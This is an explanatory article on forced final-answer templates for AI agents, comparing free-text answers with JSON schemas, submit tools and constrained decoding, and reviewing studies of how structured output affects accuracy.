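# Forced final-answer templates for AI agents: free-text reasoning and structured tool responses compared

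## What a forced final answer is

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs repeatedly, with tools such as a search engine or a file reader, until the model produces a result. Another program often has to use that result, so the developer requires it in a fixed form, called an answer template. The template may be a line that begins "Answer:", a set of named fields, or a call to a special function that ends the run. A free-text answer is prose with no required form, and a structured answer puts its content in named fields that a program can read.

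*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes structured output as the default interface between language models and software. Whether a template changes the substance of an answer or only its appearance depends partly on how a language model produces text.

### Tokens, reasoning and thinking

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it uses the scores to pick one. The software then adds that token to the input and runs the model again, so earlier tokens become context for the next prediction (Raschka, *Autoregressive text generation*). This happens strictly from left to right, according to course notes from Calvin University, so a later token cannot change an earlier one.

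An explanation can therefore affect the verdict only if the model generates it first, because every sentence of it is then part of the input from which the model produces the verdict. Step-by-step reasoning, also called chain-of-thought, relies on this. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, used a typical instruction for mathematics problems: "Think step by step, then give your final numerical answer."

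Many newer models also reason in a separate channel, usually called thinking, before their visible response begins. Lee and colleagues compare this to a hidden scratchpad. A template may leave room for visible reasoning, thinking, both or neither.

### Tool calls, schemas and the agent loop

A language model produces only text, so it cannot open a file itself, but it can generate a tool call, a structured message that names a function and supplies its arguments. The surrounding program executes the function and returns the result. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes this arrangement as a contract in which the developer specifies the available operations and the shape of their inputs, and the model chooses when to call them.

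The developer specifies that shape in a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields, their types and permitted values, and which ones the model must fill. Most schemas describe data in JSON, a text format that pairs each field's name with its value. The standard example in Anthropic's *Define tools* is a weather tool with two fields. The model must supply `location`, which is text. The `unit` field is optional and is an enum, a field limited to a fixed list of values, in this case `celsius` and `fahrenheit`.

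In an agent loop, the program sends the model the task and a list of tools, the model responds with a tool call, and the program runs the tool and sends the conversation back with the result added. This continues for as long as the responses contain tool calls. In Anthropic's interface, the loop ends when the model finishes its turn, reaches its token limit, generates a stop signal that the developer chose, or refuses. The program has to check why the loop ended, because it may have ended without an answer.

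*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known early example of this pattern. It prompted a Google model to alternate thoughts, actions and observations while answering questions using Wikipedia. Two of the model's three actions retrieved text. The third, `finish[answer]`, ended the task and submitted the text in the brackets, so the final answer was already a kind of tool call.

### A contract with a page missing

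Take an invented case. A company wants to leave a supply contract before it expires, and gives an agent a scan of the document with the question whether the contract permits early termination. The agent can open one page at a time. The table of contents lists clause 9, "Term and termination", on page 9, but the scan goes straight from page 8 to page 10. In free text, a careful agent might answer like this:

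> I can't tell from this copy because page 9, which should contain the termination clause, is missing from the scan. Clause 4 mentions "notice under clause 9", so there is probably some right to give notice, but I can't see who holds it or when it applies. Could you send the missing page?

Now suppose that the developer requires an answer that fits this schema:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
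    "verdict": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["permitted", "not permitted"]
    },
    "clause": {"type": "string"},
    "confidence": {"type": "number"}
  },
  "required": ["verdict", "clause", "confidence"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The `required` line obliges the agent to fill all three fields, and the line after it rules out any others. `confidence` holds the agent's stated confidence, the probability of being right that it writes down beside its answer. One valid result would be:

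```json
{"verdict": "permitted", "clause": "9", "confidence": 0.7}
```

An agent that had read page 9 could return the same object. The object doesn't show that the page was missing, and it doesn't include the request to send it. The agent could put a warning in `clause`, which accepts any text, but `verdict` accepts only two values and the evidence supports neither. A confidence of 0.5 would help a little, but a reader still could not tell an ambiguous clause from one the agent never saw.

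Developers still have good reasons to want the second kind of answer. A company with 3,000 contracts can sort 3,000 verdicts in a moment, but someone would have to read 3,000 paragraphs. A program could search the paragraphs for particular phrases, but models word their answers differently from one run to the next. Anthropic advises developers who are writing such a search to turn the decision into a tool call. Fixed fields also let a developer compare runs by giving the same contract to the agent twenty times, or to two different models, and counting the verdicts. A program can also act on a number. For example, dottxt, which makes structured generation software, suggests a confidence field on every action an agent takes, so that cases below some threshold go to a human.

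### From an instruction to a forced call

Templates differ in how strictly the surrounding program enforces them. The weakest kind is just an instruction in the prompt. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, a benchmark of 466 questions for AI assistants, instructed each model to report its thoughts and then finish with "FINAL ANSWER:" and a number, a few words or a comma-separated list. The model could reason at any length before the final answer. Nothing enforced the format, but GPT-4-level models followed it easily. Because every question had one short correct answer, a program could score the results by near-exact match.

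A developer can ask for JSON in the same way, by describing it in the prompt. Fan's description was 1,774 characters long and had fields for the model's understanding of the problem, the known values, the approach, a worked solution with checks, and the final answer. Models sometimes get such a format wrong. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* warns about errors such as invalid syntax, missing fields and a number where the program expects text.

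JSON mode enforces only JSON syntax. According to OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide, a response in this mode will parse as JSON but need not contain any particular fields. In the contract case, `{"answer": "page 9 is missing"}` would pass. The developer must still ask for JSON in the prompt, or the model may generate whitespace until it reaches the token limit.

A strict schema also fixes the fields, their types and their permitted values, because the software blocks any token that would break the schema. Before this feature existed, developers relied on prompting and retrying failed requests, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*. In OpenAI's tests on complex schemas, a 2024 version of GPT-4o with the feature on matched the schema every time, while an older GPT-4 model without it did so less than 40% of the time.

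The guarantee does not hold if a response hits the token limit before the object is complete, or if the model refuses on safety grounds. Providers also differ in which schema constraints they enforce. OpenAI lets a developer restrict `confidence` to values between 0 and 1, but Anthropic returns an error if the schema sets a numerical range, so the developer's own program would have to catch an out-of-range value such as 70.

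A submit tool makes the template part of the agent's loop. The tool only delivers the final answer and ends the run. UK AISI's *ReAct Agent*, a documentation page for the software the UK's AI Security Institute uses to test models, describes a loop that runs until the model calls `submit()`. If the model stops calling tools without submitting, it receives a message encouraging it to continue or submit. dottxt describes a similar design that uses a single schema with two branches. At each step, the model must fill in either the tool-call branch or the final-answer branch, and a program reads one field to tell which one the model filled in.

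The strongest form is a forced tool call, an interface setting that requires the model to call a tool in its next response. The developer can name the tool or let the model pick one from the list. Either way, in Anthropic's interface, the response starts with the call, with no text or thinking before it. Some models, including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, return an error when the setting is used. Anthropic recommends that developers let these models choose the tool and apply a strict schema to the arguments. On a model that accepts the setting, forcing the submit tool in the contract agent's first response would produce a verdict before the agent had opened any pages.

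### Shape, moment and permission to decline

This ranking is rough because it mixes different kinds of constraint. A strict schema fixes more about the shape of the answer than a submit tool that takes one piece of free text, but only the submit tool controls how the run ends. A more useful comparison covers what shape the answer must have, when the agent must give it, and whether the agent may decline to give one. Declining because the evidence or the model's knowledge is insufficient is called abstention.

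| Template | Shape of the answer | Moment of the answer | Room to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer:" line | Requested, not enforced | When the agent stops calling tools | Yes, in words |
| JSON requested in the prompt | Requested, not enforced | When the agent stops calling tools | Yes, by departing from the format |
| JSON mode | Valid JSON with any fields | When the agent stops calling tools | Yes, in a field the model adds |
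| Strict schema | Fields, types and permitted values | When the agent stops calling tools | Only if a field permits it |
| Submit tool | Whatever the tool's arguments require | When the agent calls the tool | Depends on the arguments |
| Forced call to a submit tool | Whatever the tool's arguments require | The next response | Depends on the arguments |

Developers can most easily overlook the last column, because a field can be required and still let the agent abstain. OpenAI's strict mode makes every field required, but a developer can let a field hold `null`, the JSON value for "nothing here". The agent then has to fill the field but can still abstain. A permitted value that lets the agent abstain, such as `null` or "insufficient evidence", is an escape value. Escape values are older than strict schemas. One of the datasets that Yao and colleagues used asks whether Wikipedia supports a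 claim, and its labels are SUPPORTS, REFUTES and NOT ENOUGH INFO, so their agent could finish a run by reporting that the evidence was lacking. The contract agent would have the same option if its developer added "insufficient evidence" to the two verdicts, and the answer's fields and timing would stay the same.

A safety refusal does not fill this gap. It can depart from a strict schema, but it is meant for requests the model should not fulfil, and reading a contract is harmless.

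Studies of templates often change more than one of these things at once, and people then attribute the whole effect to "JSON" or "structured output". Fan gave GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, the same 100 hard mathematics problems under four arrangements. It solved 60% in free text, 51% in JSON mode, 34% with the long JSON description in the prompt and 10% with a forced tool call. The 50-point drop from free text to the forced call can't all be attributed to JSON. The drop in JSON mode, which guaranteed only valid JSON, was too small to be statistically reliable. The forced call changed when the model answered as well as the format, since in practice the model generated the arguments with no reasoning before them. Stricter enforcement also didn't always mean a lower score. The prompted format, which nothing enforced, did worse than JSON mode, and Fan attributes the difference to the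 number of fields it demanded.

Other experiments isolate one factor better. Lee and colleagues kept the prompt the same and switched enforcement on and off, which separates the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) kept the input and question the same and compared free text, a schema with escape values and a schema without them, to find out how often models invent an answer when they have no permitted way to abstain. Neither design tests the effect of when an agent must answer. Testing that requires comparing agents that have the same question and the same fields to fill, where one may keep opening pages and the other must answer immediately.

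## How the form is enforced during generation

In constrained decoding, the software blocks tokens that would break the schema. It does this after the model has scored the tokens and before picking one, so the model itself is unchanged.

### Masking step by step

With the contract schema, generation goes like this:

1. The software compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every text that would count as a valid answer.
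2. A parser compares the text so far with the grammar and returns the tokens that could still lead to a valid answer. At the start these are an opening brace and a few variants of it, such as a brace followed by a quotation mark.
3. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero, which engineers call masking.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
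5. It picks a token using these new probabilities, adds it to the text and returns to step 2, until the object is complete.

The parser has to run after every token because the set of valid tokens keeps changing. In OpenAI's example of a schema with one numeric field, `value`, an opening brace is valid at the start but not once the model has generated `{"val`. OpenAI uses a context-free grammar, which can describe objects nested to any depth. Simpler methods generally can't, so they may fail to match brackets in deeply nested JSON.

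*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023), an early account of the method, notes that it works with any rule for picking tokens but needs the model's probabilities at every step. Services such as OpenAI's did not provide that access, so developers could not add their own grammars.

Compiling the schema is the slow step. In 2024, OpenAI took under 10 seconds to compile a typical schema on the first request and up to a minute for a complex one. Anthropic keeps a compiled grammar for 24 hours after its last use and stops compiling any schema that takes more than 180 seconds. OpenAI also trained its model to understand complicated schemas. The model scored 93% on the company's benchmark with training alone and 100% with masking added.

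Steps 3 and 4 fit in one formula. Let $p(t)$ be the model's probability for token $t$ after the text so far, and let $V$ be the set of valid tokens. The software then samples from

$$p_C(t) = \frac{p(t)}{Z} \ \text{ if } t \in V, \quad p_C(t) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}, \quad \text{where } Z = \sum_{u \in V} p(u)$$

$Z$ is the share of the model's probability that falls on valid tokens. If the model already follows the format, $Z$ is close to 1 and masking changes almost nothing.

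### The contract example in numbers

Suppose the contract agent has generated `{"verdict": "` and the model puts 0.30 on "permitted", 0.15 on "not permitted" and 0.55 on "cannot tell", each treated as a single token for simplicity. The schema allows only the first two, so $Z$ is 0.45. Masking sets "cannot tell", the model's most likely answer, to zero and raises "permitted" to 0.67 and "not permitted" to 0.33. The program will receive "permitted" two times out of three, or every time if the software always picks the most probable token, as it does at temperature 0.

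A model that assigns 0.66 to "permitted", 0.33 to "not permitted" and only 0.01 to "cannot tell" would produce the same result after masking, 0.67 and 0.33. The two cases differ only in $Z$, the total probability of the two allowed answers before masking, which is 0.45 in the first case and 0.99 in the second. The answer has no field for $Z$, so a reader can't tell the cases apart.

The grammar may also reduce the agent's doubt earlier than this. It requires an opening brace first, so the agent can't begin with "I can't tell", as it could in free text. By the time the model reaches the verdict, its input already contains the start of an object with a verdict in it, so the probabilities there may show less doubt than a free-text answer would have.

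### Valid tokens and valid answers

The parser checks only whether a token could lead to a valid answer, not how likely the model is to produce one after that token. This can badly distort the results.

Masking invalid tokens one at a time can reverse which valid answers a model is more likely to produce. For example, a model might start its answer with token A 90% of the time and with token B 10% of the time, with valid continuations 1% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B. Both tokens can lead to a valid answer, so the mask blocks neither, and the software picks A 90% of the time. If the same model generates 1,000 answers with no mask, about 900 start with A, of which 9 are valid, and 100 start with B, of which 90 are valid. Among the 99 valid answers, 91% start with B. Keeping only the valid answers, which statisticians call conditioning on a valid answer, preserves the model's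 relative probabilities for those answers.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, asked Mixtral, an open model, for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, and it complied about 90% of the time. They then added a grammar that accepts 00000 and any five-digit string that starts with 1. When masking enforced this grammar, only 30% of the strings ended in 1. The model chose 0 or 1 as the first digit about equally often, and after a 0 the only valid string left was 00000. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) works through an idealised version in which the model has no preference between strings. The grammar accepts 17 strings, so each should come up one time in 17, but masking produces 00000 half the time.

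The contract agent could run into the same problem. Suppose the model expresses doubt with "not stated" instead of "cannot tell", with the same probabilities as before, and that "not" and "permitted" are each one token. The first token is then "not" with probability 0.70 and "permitted" with probability 0.30. Both are valid, because "not" could be the start of "not permitted", so the mask removes neither. After "not", the only valid continuation is "permitted". The agent would therefore return "not permitted" 70% of the time, compared with 33% under conditioning, although the model gave that verdict the lowest probability of the three. A developer can reduce this risk by choosing values such as "allowed" and "forbidden", which don't start like a common expression of doubt.

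Exact conditioning needs one more term for each token:

$$p^*(t) = \frac{p(t)\,c(t)}{\sum_{u} p(u)\,c(u)}$$

Here $c(t)$ is the probability that the model, continuing freely after $t$, would produce a valid answer. Park and colleagues call it expected future grammaticality. It is 0.01 for A and 0.9 for B, which gives B a probability of 0.09 / 0.099, or 91%. Masking in effect sets $c$ to 1 for every token that can still lead to a valid answer. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) derives an equivalent rule from the theory of random processes. Computing $c$ exactly requires summing the model's probabilities over all valid continuations, which *GrammarRL* (2026) describes as generally impractical.

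Park and colleagues call the problem of producing valid answers in the right proportions "grammar-aligned decoding". Their method, ASAp, starts as ordinary masking and improves as it draws more samples. After each sample, it uses the probability the model gave to blocked tokens to lower its estimates of $c$, working backwards from the end of the answer. In the example with zeros and ones, a single draw of 00000 cuts the estimated probability of a valid string starting with 0 from 0.45 to less than one in a hundred million, so the next string will almost certainly start with 1.

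The estimates provably converge to the true values as samples accumulate. In tests on writing small programs and parsing sentences, ASAp's outputs were often more probable under the original model than those from ordinary masking. But its first sample is no better than ordinary masking, and an agent usually submits only one answer.

More recent work uses other methods. *The Parser Already Knows* proposes a lightweight correction, and *GrammarRL* trains the model with the mask on and rewards good complete answers. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) lists another method, which repeatedly revises valid beginnings until the samples approach the right proportions. OpenAI's 2024 account of its system describes plain masking.

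Masking can also interfere with how a model splits text into tokens. A model may normally write a brace and a quotation mark as one token, while a grammar treats them as two symbols. Enforcement software that handles this badly makes the model produce unusual token sequences. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that these mismatches can lower accuracy significantly, and proposed a method that intervenes as little as possible.

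### When masking cannot lower accuracy

Masking can distort the proportions without making answers worse. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, proved that masking cannot lower expected accuracy if the schema permits the correct answer and if the prompt, the reasoning before the answer and the expected format are the same with and without the mask.

The proof is short. Suppose the correct answer consists of the tokens $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_T$. Without a mask, the probability $P$ of generating it is the product of the model's probabilities for those tokens, each given the ones before. The schema permits the correct answer, so the mask never blocks any of them. It only divides each probability by the $Z$ for that step:

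$$P_C = \frac{P}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T} \geq P$$

Each $Z$ is at most 1, so dividing by it can't make the result smaller. When a question has one correct answer, expected accuracy is the probability of generating that answer, so accuracy can't fall. It rises if the mask removes any probability on the way to that answer. For example, if the contract does permit early termination, masking raises the chance of the correct verdict from 0.30 to 0.67.

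This result is compatible with the distortion that Park and colleagues found, because the two papers compare masking with different things. Nguyen and colleagues compare it with a single unmasked attempt, counting an answer in the wrong format as wrong. If the correct answer in the earlier example of A and B is the only valid one that starts with B, an unmasked model generates it 9% of the time, and masking raises that to 10%. A developer who let the model retry until its answer was valid would get the correct one 91% of the time, after about ten attempts on average. Masking therefore does no worse than a single unmasked attempt, but it can do much worse than retrying.

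The first condition is easy to break by accident. When a developer turns on structured outputs in Anthropic's interface, the model also receives an extra system prompt that explains the expected format, so comparing results with the feature on and off changes both the prompt and the mask. In experiments that separate the two, the prompt reduces accuracy more than the mask does.

A schema can break the second condition because of a small formatting mismatch. Models often wrap JSON in Markdown code fences. If the developer's program accepts fenced answers as correct but the grammar doesn't allow them, the mask blocks correct answers. Nguyen and colleagues advise making the schema allow every format the developer would accept.

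The second condition also fails when the correct response is to abstain and the schema does not allow it. In the contract example, the agent has not seen page 9, so "cannot tell" is the correct answer. Its probability is 0.55 without the mask and zero with it. Nguyen and colleagues say their condition usually holds in practice, because a developer can fix the format and let the answer field contain any text. But a developer who wants to sort 3,000 contracts by verdict has a good reason to restrict that field. Their main experiments could not reveal this problem, because every question was a mathematics or letter puzzle with a correct answer.

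One small test in the paper did block the correct answers. Four models had to label film reviews as "Positive" or "Negative", but the mask allowed only substitutes such as "Good", "Favorable", "Bad" and "Critical". Accuracy was 5.6 to 9.2 percentage points lower than with no mask. The paper presents this as encouraging for content filtering, because the models mostly conveyed the right judgment in other words. The `verdict` field in the contract schema, however, has no substitute value that a model could use to express doubt.

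### Format, validity and reasoning constraints

Nguyen and colleagues separate constraints by what they restrict:

- A format constraint fixes the syntax and lets the answer itself be any text.
- A validity constraint also limits the answer to values that could be right, such as a whole number from 0 to 999 for problems from AIME, a mathematics competition.
- A reasoning constraint dictates part of the reasoning. In their tests, it made the model begin with "Let's think step by step".

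The list of two verdicts in the contract schema is a validity constraint.

The tests covered ten open models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters and thinking switched off. Validity constraints gave the most consistent improvements, up to 17.4 percentage points. The largest improvement came from Llama3-8B on a task that involved joining the last letters of four names. The model reasoned in free text and then answered in JSON. It scored 53.6% with no mask, 53.6% with a format constraint, and 71.0% with a validity constraint that also required the answer to be exactly four letters long.

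In one of the paper's examples, the model's reasoning correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, but its final answer was "oya". The validity constraint ruled out a three-letter answer, and the model produced "oyaa". In other examples, the constraint removed an extra letter or the spaces between letters. In these cases, the model had already worked out the answer and made a mistake only when writing it down.

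The 17.4-point gain is therefore a poor guide to what other developers should expect. The mask revealed the exact length of the answer, which is a strong hint, and the paper tested validity constraints mainly on this task and a harder version with eight names. Better models also had less to gain. Qwen3.5-27B, the largest model tested on the task, improved from 93.9% to 95.7%. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* reports a similar pattern for code, where well-chosen constraints helped a 2-billion-parameter model more than a 32-billion-parameter one.

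Format constraints sometimes raised scores much more, mostly because more answers could be parsed. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B scored 0% when asked for JSON without a mask and 86.7% with format and validity constraints. The parser accepted only 0.2% of the unmasked answers. It rejected JSON inside a code block and JSON that followed ordinary prose, so a more tolerant parser would probably have made gains like this smaller.

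Constraining the reasoning with a forced opening generally helped on GSM8K and AIME problems, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's AIME score by 6.6 points. The theorem doesn't rule out such losses, because the constraint changes the reasoning. If the constraint blocks every line of reasoning that leads to the correct answer, accuracy drops to zero. If it blocks only some of them, it could raise or lower accuracy.

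Validity constraints caused both the paper's best results and the failure in the contract example. They help when the developer knows every answer that could be right. This is possible when the task is to give the last letters of four names, because there are always four letters. It is harder with a yes-or-no question about a scanned contract, which may not contain enough information to support either answer.

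### What strict modes guarantee

OpenAI and Anthropic both promise that a completed answer will match the schema, but Anthropic doesn't guarantee the capitalisation of enum values. Its models may return "not Permitted" where the schema has "not permitted", with no error, so a program that checks for an exact match would miss the verdict.

The promise applies only to schemas that the provider can compile. Anthropic allows at most 16 fields per request that accept more than one type. A field that can hold either text or `null` counts towards this limit, so a developer can't make every field in a long form nullable. Anthropic also puts required fields before optional ones, whatever their order in the schema. An optional explanation would therefore come after a required verdict and couldn't affect it, even if the developer had placed the explanation first.

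The grammar doesn't apply to thinking, so a Claude model with thinking turned on can reason freely about the missing page before it answers, but it must still choose one of the two verdicts.

Several things can go wrong even with a strict schema, and they differ in how easily a program can notice them:

| Problem | Does a strict schema prevent it? | How a program can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing field, wrong type or value outside the enum | Yes, apart from capitalisation at Anthropic | By checking the answer against the schema |
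| Answer cut off at the token limit | No | From the reason that generation stopped |
| Answer cut off by OpenAI's content filter | No | From the reason that generation stopped |
| Safety refusal | No | From a refusal marker in the response |
| False value of the right type | No | Not from the format |

Anthropic returns refusals with the same status code as a successful request, so a program that checks only for errors may try to read a refusal as an answer. A field that asks for the model's step-by-step reasoning can lead to a refusal, and Anthropic recommends asking for a short explanation instead.

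False values are the hardest problem to catch. When OpenAI launched the feature, it warned that a model can still make mistakes inside a valid object, such as getting a step in an equation wrong.

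## How much accuracy a structured answer costs

The accuracy loss from a template is a model's accuracy with free-text answers minus its accuracy with structured answers to the same questions. If a model solves 80 of 100 problems in prose and 74 in JSON, the loss is 6 percentage points. A negative loss means that the structure helped. Published results range from a loss of more than 60 points to a gain of more than 20. Much of that spread comes from how researchers wrote the prompts, how many fields they asked for and how they read the answers.

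### The 2024 dispute

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free text with JSON, XML and YAML on five small models of the time, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3-8B. The structured answers had only two fields, reasoning and answer. Wording alone can change a model's score, so the researchers averaged each result over nine versions of the prompt.

Structured answers mostly lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks. On the GSM8K school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76.0% in free text and 49.3% when the prompt described a JSON schema. Llama-3-8B fell from 75.1% to 48.9%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash's score barely changed. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest drop, from 86.5% to 23.4%, but 60% of its JSON answers did not parse, so invalid syntax probably explains much of the drop. When the prompt asked for JSON without giving a schema, Claude 3 Haiku scored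 87.0% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 74.7%, about the same as in free text.

One cause of the lower accuracy was the order of the fields. When asked to join the last letters of names, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode put the answer field before the reasoning field in every response, so the reasoning could not affect the answer.

On classification tasks, however, where the model picks from a fixed list, JSON mode was competitive with free text and sometimes better. With JSON mode, Gemini 1.5 Flash was substantially better at choosing among 49 possible diagnoses for a patient. Tam and colleagues suggest that limiting the possible answers prevents some mistakes.

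Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* on behalf of dottxt, whose Outlines library enforces schemas on open models. The main objection was that the free-text and JSON prompts did not match. One JSON-mode prompt contained the instruction "You must use the tool" but did not name a tool, mention JSON or list any fields.

The second objection concerned parsing. Tam and colleagues had used another model to extract the final answer from each response. On the same set of recorded free-text answers from Llama-3-8B, accuracy was 57% with that method, 35% with a strict search for the phrase that the prompt had requested, and 61% with a handful of looser search patterns.

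Kurt then reran three of the reasoning tasks on Llama-3-8B with new prompts, and scores were slightly higher with enforced structure on each: 78% against 77% on GSM8K, 77% against 73% on last letters, and 44% against 41% on tracking shuffled objects. dottxt has a commercial interest in this result, and the differences are small. The 4 points on last letters amount to 6 questions out of 150. The 73% baseline on that task was also JSON, which the same prompt requested but nothing enforced. Kurt therefore showed that enforcement did no harm once the model had a good JSON prompt, but not how accurate JSON answers are compared with prose.

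Tam and colleagues also tested OpenAI's strict schemas on GPT-4o-mini and found smaller differences. Compared with free text, the strict schema scored 2.9 points lower on GSM8K, 1.1 points lower on shuffled objects and 3.0 points higher on last letters. JSON mode scored 6 to 8 points lower than free text on all three. A developer who read both sides and ran new tests reported in *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs* (2024) that GPT-4o-mini lost accuracy on some tasks and that results for Gemini 1.5 Flash were mixed.

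### Asking for a format and enforcing it

The dispute did not settle whether the loss in accuracy comes from asking the model for a format or from enforcing that format. Better enforcement software can only fix the loss caused by enforcement.

Lee and colleagues separated the two in April 2026, using ten models and four formats: JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX (a markup language for scientific documents). They tested reasoning with 500 competition mathematics problems, 198 graduate-level science questions and 500 logic puzzles in which the solver uses a list of clues to match entities to attributes. The structured answer again had two fields, with the reasoning first.

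Six of the models had 3 to 32 billion parameters and were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. All six lost accuracy on average. When the format was requested but not enforced, the average loss ranged from 0.9 points for Olmo3.1-32B to 6.6 points for Qwen3-8B.

There were 144 comparisons, one for each combination of model, test and format with enforcement on or off. Accuracy was significantly lower with structure in 72 of them and significantly higher in 4. Mathematics accounted for 40 of the 72 losses. The science questions accounted for only 6, perhaps partly because there were 198 of them, too few for any but fairly large differences to be statistically significant.

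Asking for the format in the prompt, with its grammar and two worked examples, lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6. The theorem that constrained decoding can't lower accuracy doesn't rule out this second drop, because the grammar here covered the reasoning field as well as the answer. The scoring also gave credit for correct answers in an invalid format, so constrained decoding couldn't raise the score by fixing format errors.

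That scoring rule matters for the study's most quoted comparison. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. Accuracy in free text was 61.5%. A program that can use only valid objects would still have done better with enforcement. If validity and correctness were unrelated, about 32% of the unenforced answers and 51% of the enforced ones would have been both valid and correct.

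Lee and colleagues also confirmed that parsing can exaggerate the loss. They first scored the mathematics answers with fixed extraction rules and found an average loss of 10.1 points. Many of the supposed errors were correct answers in markup that the rules couldn't read, such as "10%" where the answer key had "10". When a language model judged whether two answers were equivalent, the loss fell to 6.6 points, so about a third of the apparent loss was measurement error.

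The format changed many more individual answers than the drop of 4 to 6 points in average accuracy suggests. Models gave a wrong structured answer to about a quarter of the questions they got right in free text. These made up roughly 15 of every 100 questions, so about 10 others must have gone from wrong to right. Some of these changes are due to chance, because the models ran at temperature 1, where two free-text attempts at the same question can also give different answers.

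Length may help explain the rest. Structured outputs were shorter than free-text ones in 71% of pairs, and answers changed from right to wrong most often where the length had changed most, in either direction. The pattern was nearly the same with and without enforcement. This fits the idea that asking for an object leads the model to write a different, usually shorter, chain of reasoning, but a correlation with length can't prove it.

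Asking five models to write in LaTeX also lowered the scores that a judge model gave their writing, by 4.8 to 15.7 points out of 100. To check whether the judge disliked the markup itself, the researchers removed it and scored the text again, and the scores hardly changed.

However, three of the four closed models, which only their developers can run, did better on average when the prompt requested a format. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano gained between 1.2 and 2.5 points, while GPT-5-nano, the oldest, lost 5.2 points on the reasoning tests. Lee and colleagues can't tell whether the three that improved had special training on structured output or are better in general.

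GPT-5.4-nano did well with an enforced JSON schema, but its mathematics score dropped by 59 points when the software enforced XML. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation. The older GPT-5-nano scored 86.7% on the same prompt, compared with 29.5% for GPT-5.4-nano, so newer models are not always more reliable with an unusual format.

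### A long form on hard problems

Lee and colleagues used short schemas. In June 2026, Fan tested the effect of a form that takes a lot of work to fill in, using the long JSON description, where every field comes before the final answer.

A model might do worse with such a prompt just because it is long. Fan therefore wrote a third prompt that asked for the same analysis in ordinary prose, with headings but no JSON. On 100 of the hardest problems from the same mathematics collection that Lee and colleagues used, the average accuracy over three runs was:

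| Model | Short prompt, prose | Detailed prompt, prose | Detailed prompt, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Haiku scored 36 points lower with JSON than with the short prompt, and GPT-4o-mini scored 28 points lower. The matched prose prompt accounts for about 8 of those points for each model, which leaves 28 for Haiku and 19 for GPT-4o-mini. On the easier GSM8K problems, the same long form did not significantly change any model's score.

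Most of Haiku's remaining gap came from a limit on response length. Fan capped responses at 2,048 tokens, and 49% of Haiku's JSON responses reached the cap before they were complete. Of those 49 responses, 45 were wrong. With a cap of 8,192 tokens, Haiku's JSON score rose to 84.0%, only 4.7 points below its score with the short prompt. It was also higher than its 80.7% score with the detailed prose prompt, though Fan did not rerun that prompt with the higher cap. These results provide little evidence that JSON syntax itself harmed Haiku's mathematics.

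Sonnet avoided this problem because it wrote less. On the problems that both models solved with the short prompt, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku 665.

Truncation can't explain GPT-4o-mini's loss. None of its responses reached the cap, and quadrupling the cap raised its score only from 34% to 36%. Fan attributes the loss to limited capacity, some of which the model spends on keeping track of brackets, field names and quotation marks instead of on the mathematics. As evidence, Fan compares schemas of different lengths. GPT-4o-mini scored 59.0% in free text, 58.3% with one reasoning field and an answer, 47.1% with a structured list of steps and 36.3% with the full form. But the longer schemas also had more fields, deeper nesting and longer prompts, so the experiment doesn't show which of these lowered the score. A simpler explanation is that the extra fields lead the model through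 work that doesn't help solve the problem.

The result for Sonnet is less certain than it looks in the table. When Fan later reran the long form, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, about 30 points lower than before. Fan attributes the drop to changes in the provider's servers and kept the original figures. But Sonnet's scores with free text and the shorter schemas were stable in the rerun. A general server fault should have affected those too, so the updated service may have had trouble with the long form itself.

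### Why two studies disagree about Haiku 4.5

Lee and colleagues found that Haiku 4.5 lost nothing with structured answers, and Fan found that it lost 36 points. The two studies differ in the schema, the token cap and the difficulty of the problems. Put side by side, their results for JSON requested in the prompt are quite consistent:

| Study | Schema | Mathematics problems | Token cap | Change from free text |
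|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Two fields | Mixed difficulty | 8,192 | +1.1 points |
| Fan | Two fields | Hardest level | 2,048 | +4.3 points |
| Fan | Long form | School level | 2,048 | 0.0 points |
| Fan | Long form | Hardest level | 2,048 | −36.2 points |
| Fan | Long form | Hardest level | 8,192 | −4.7 points |

The large loss appears only when hard problems, the long form and the length cap are combined. A short schema did not reduce accuracy even on the hardest problems, and the long form did not reduce it on easy ones. Hard problems need long solutions and the long form adds more text, so the responses exceeded the cap. Raising the cap recovered most of the lost accuracy.

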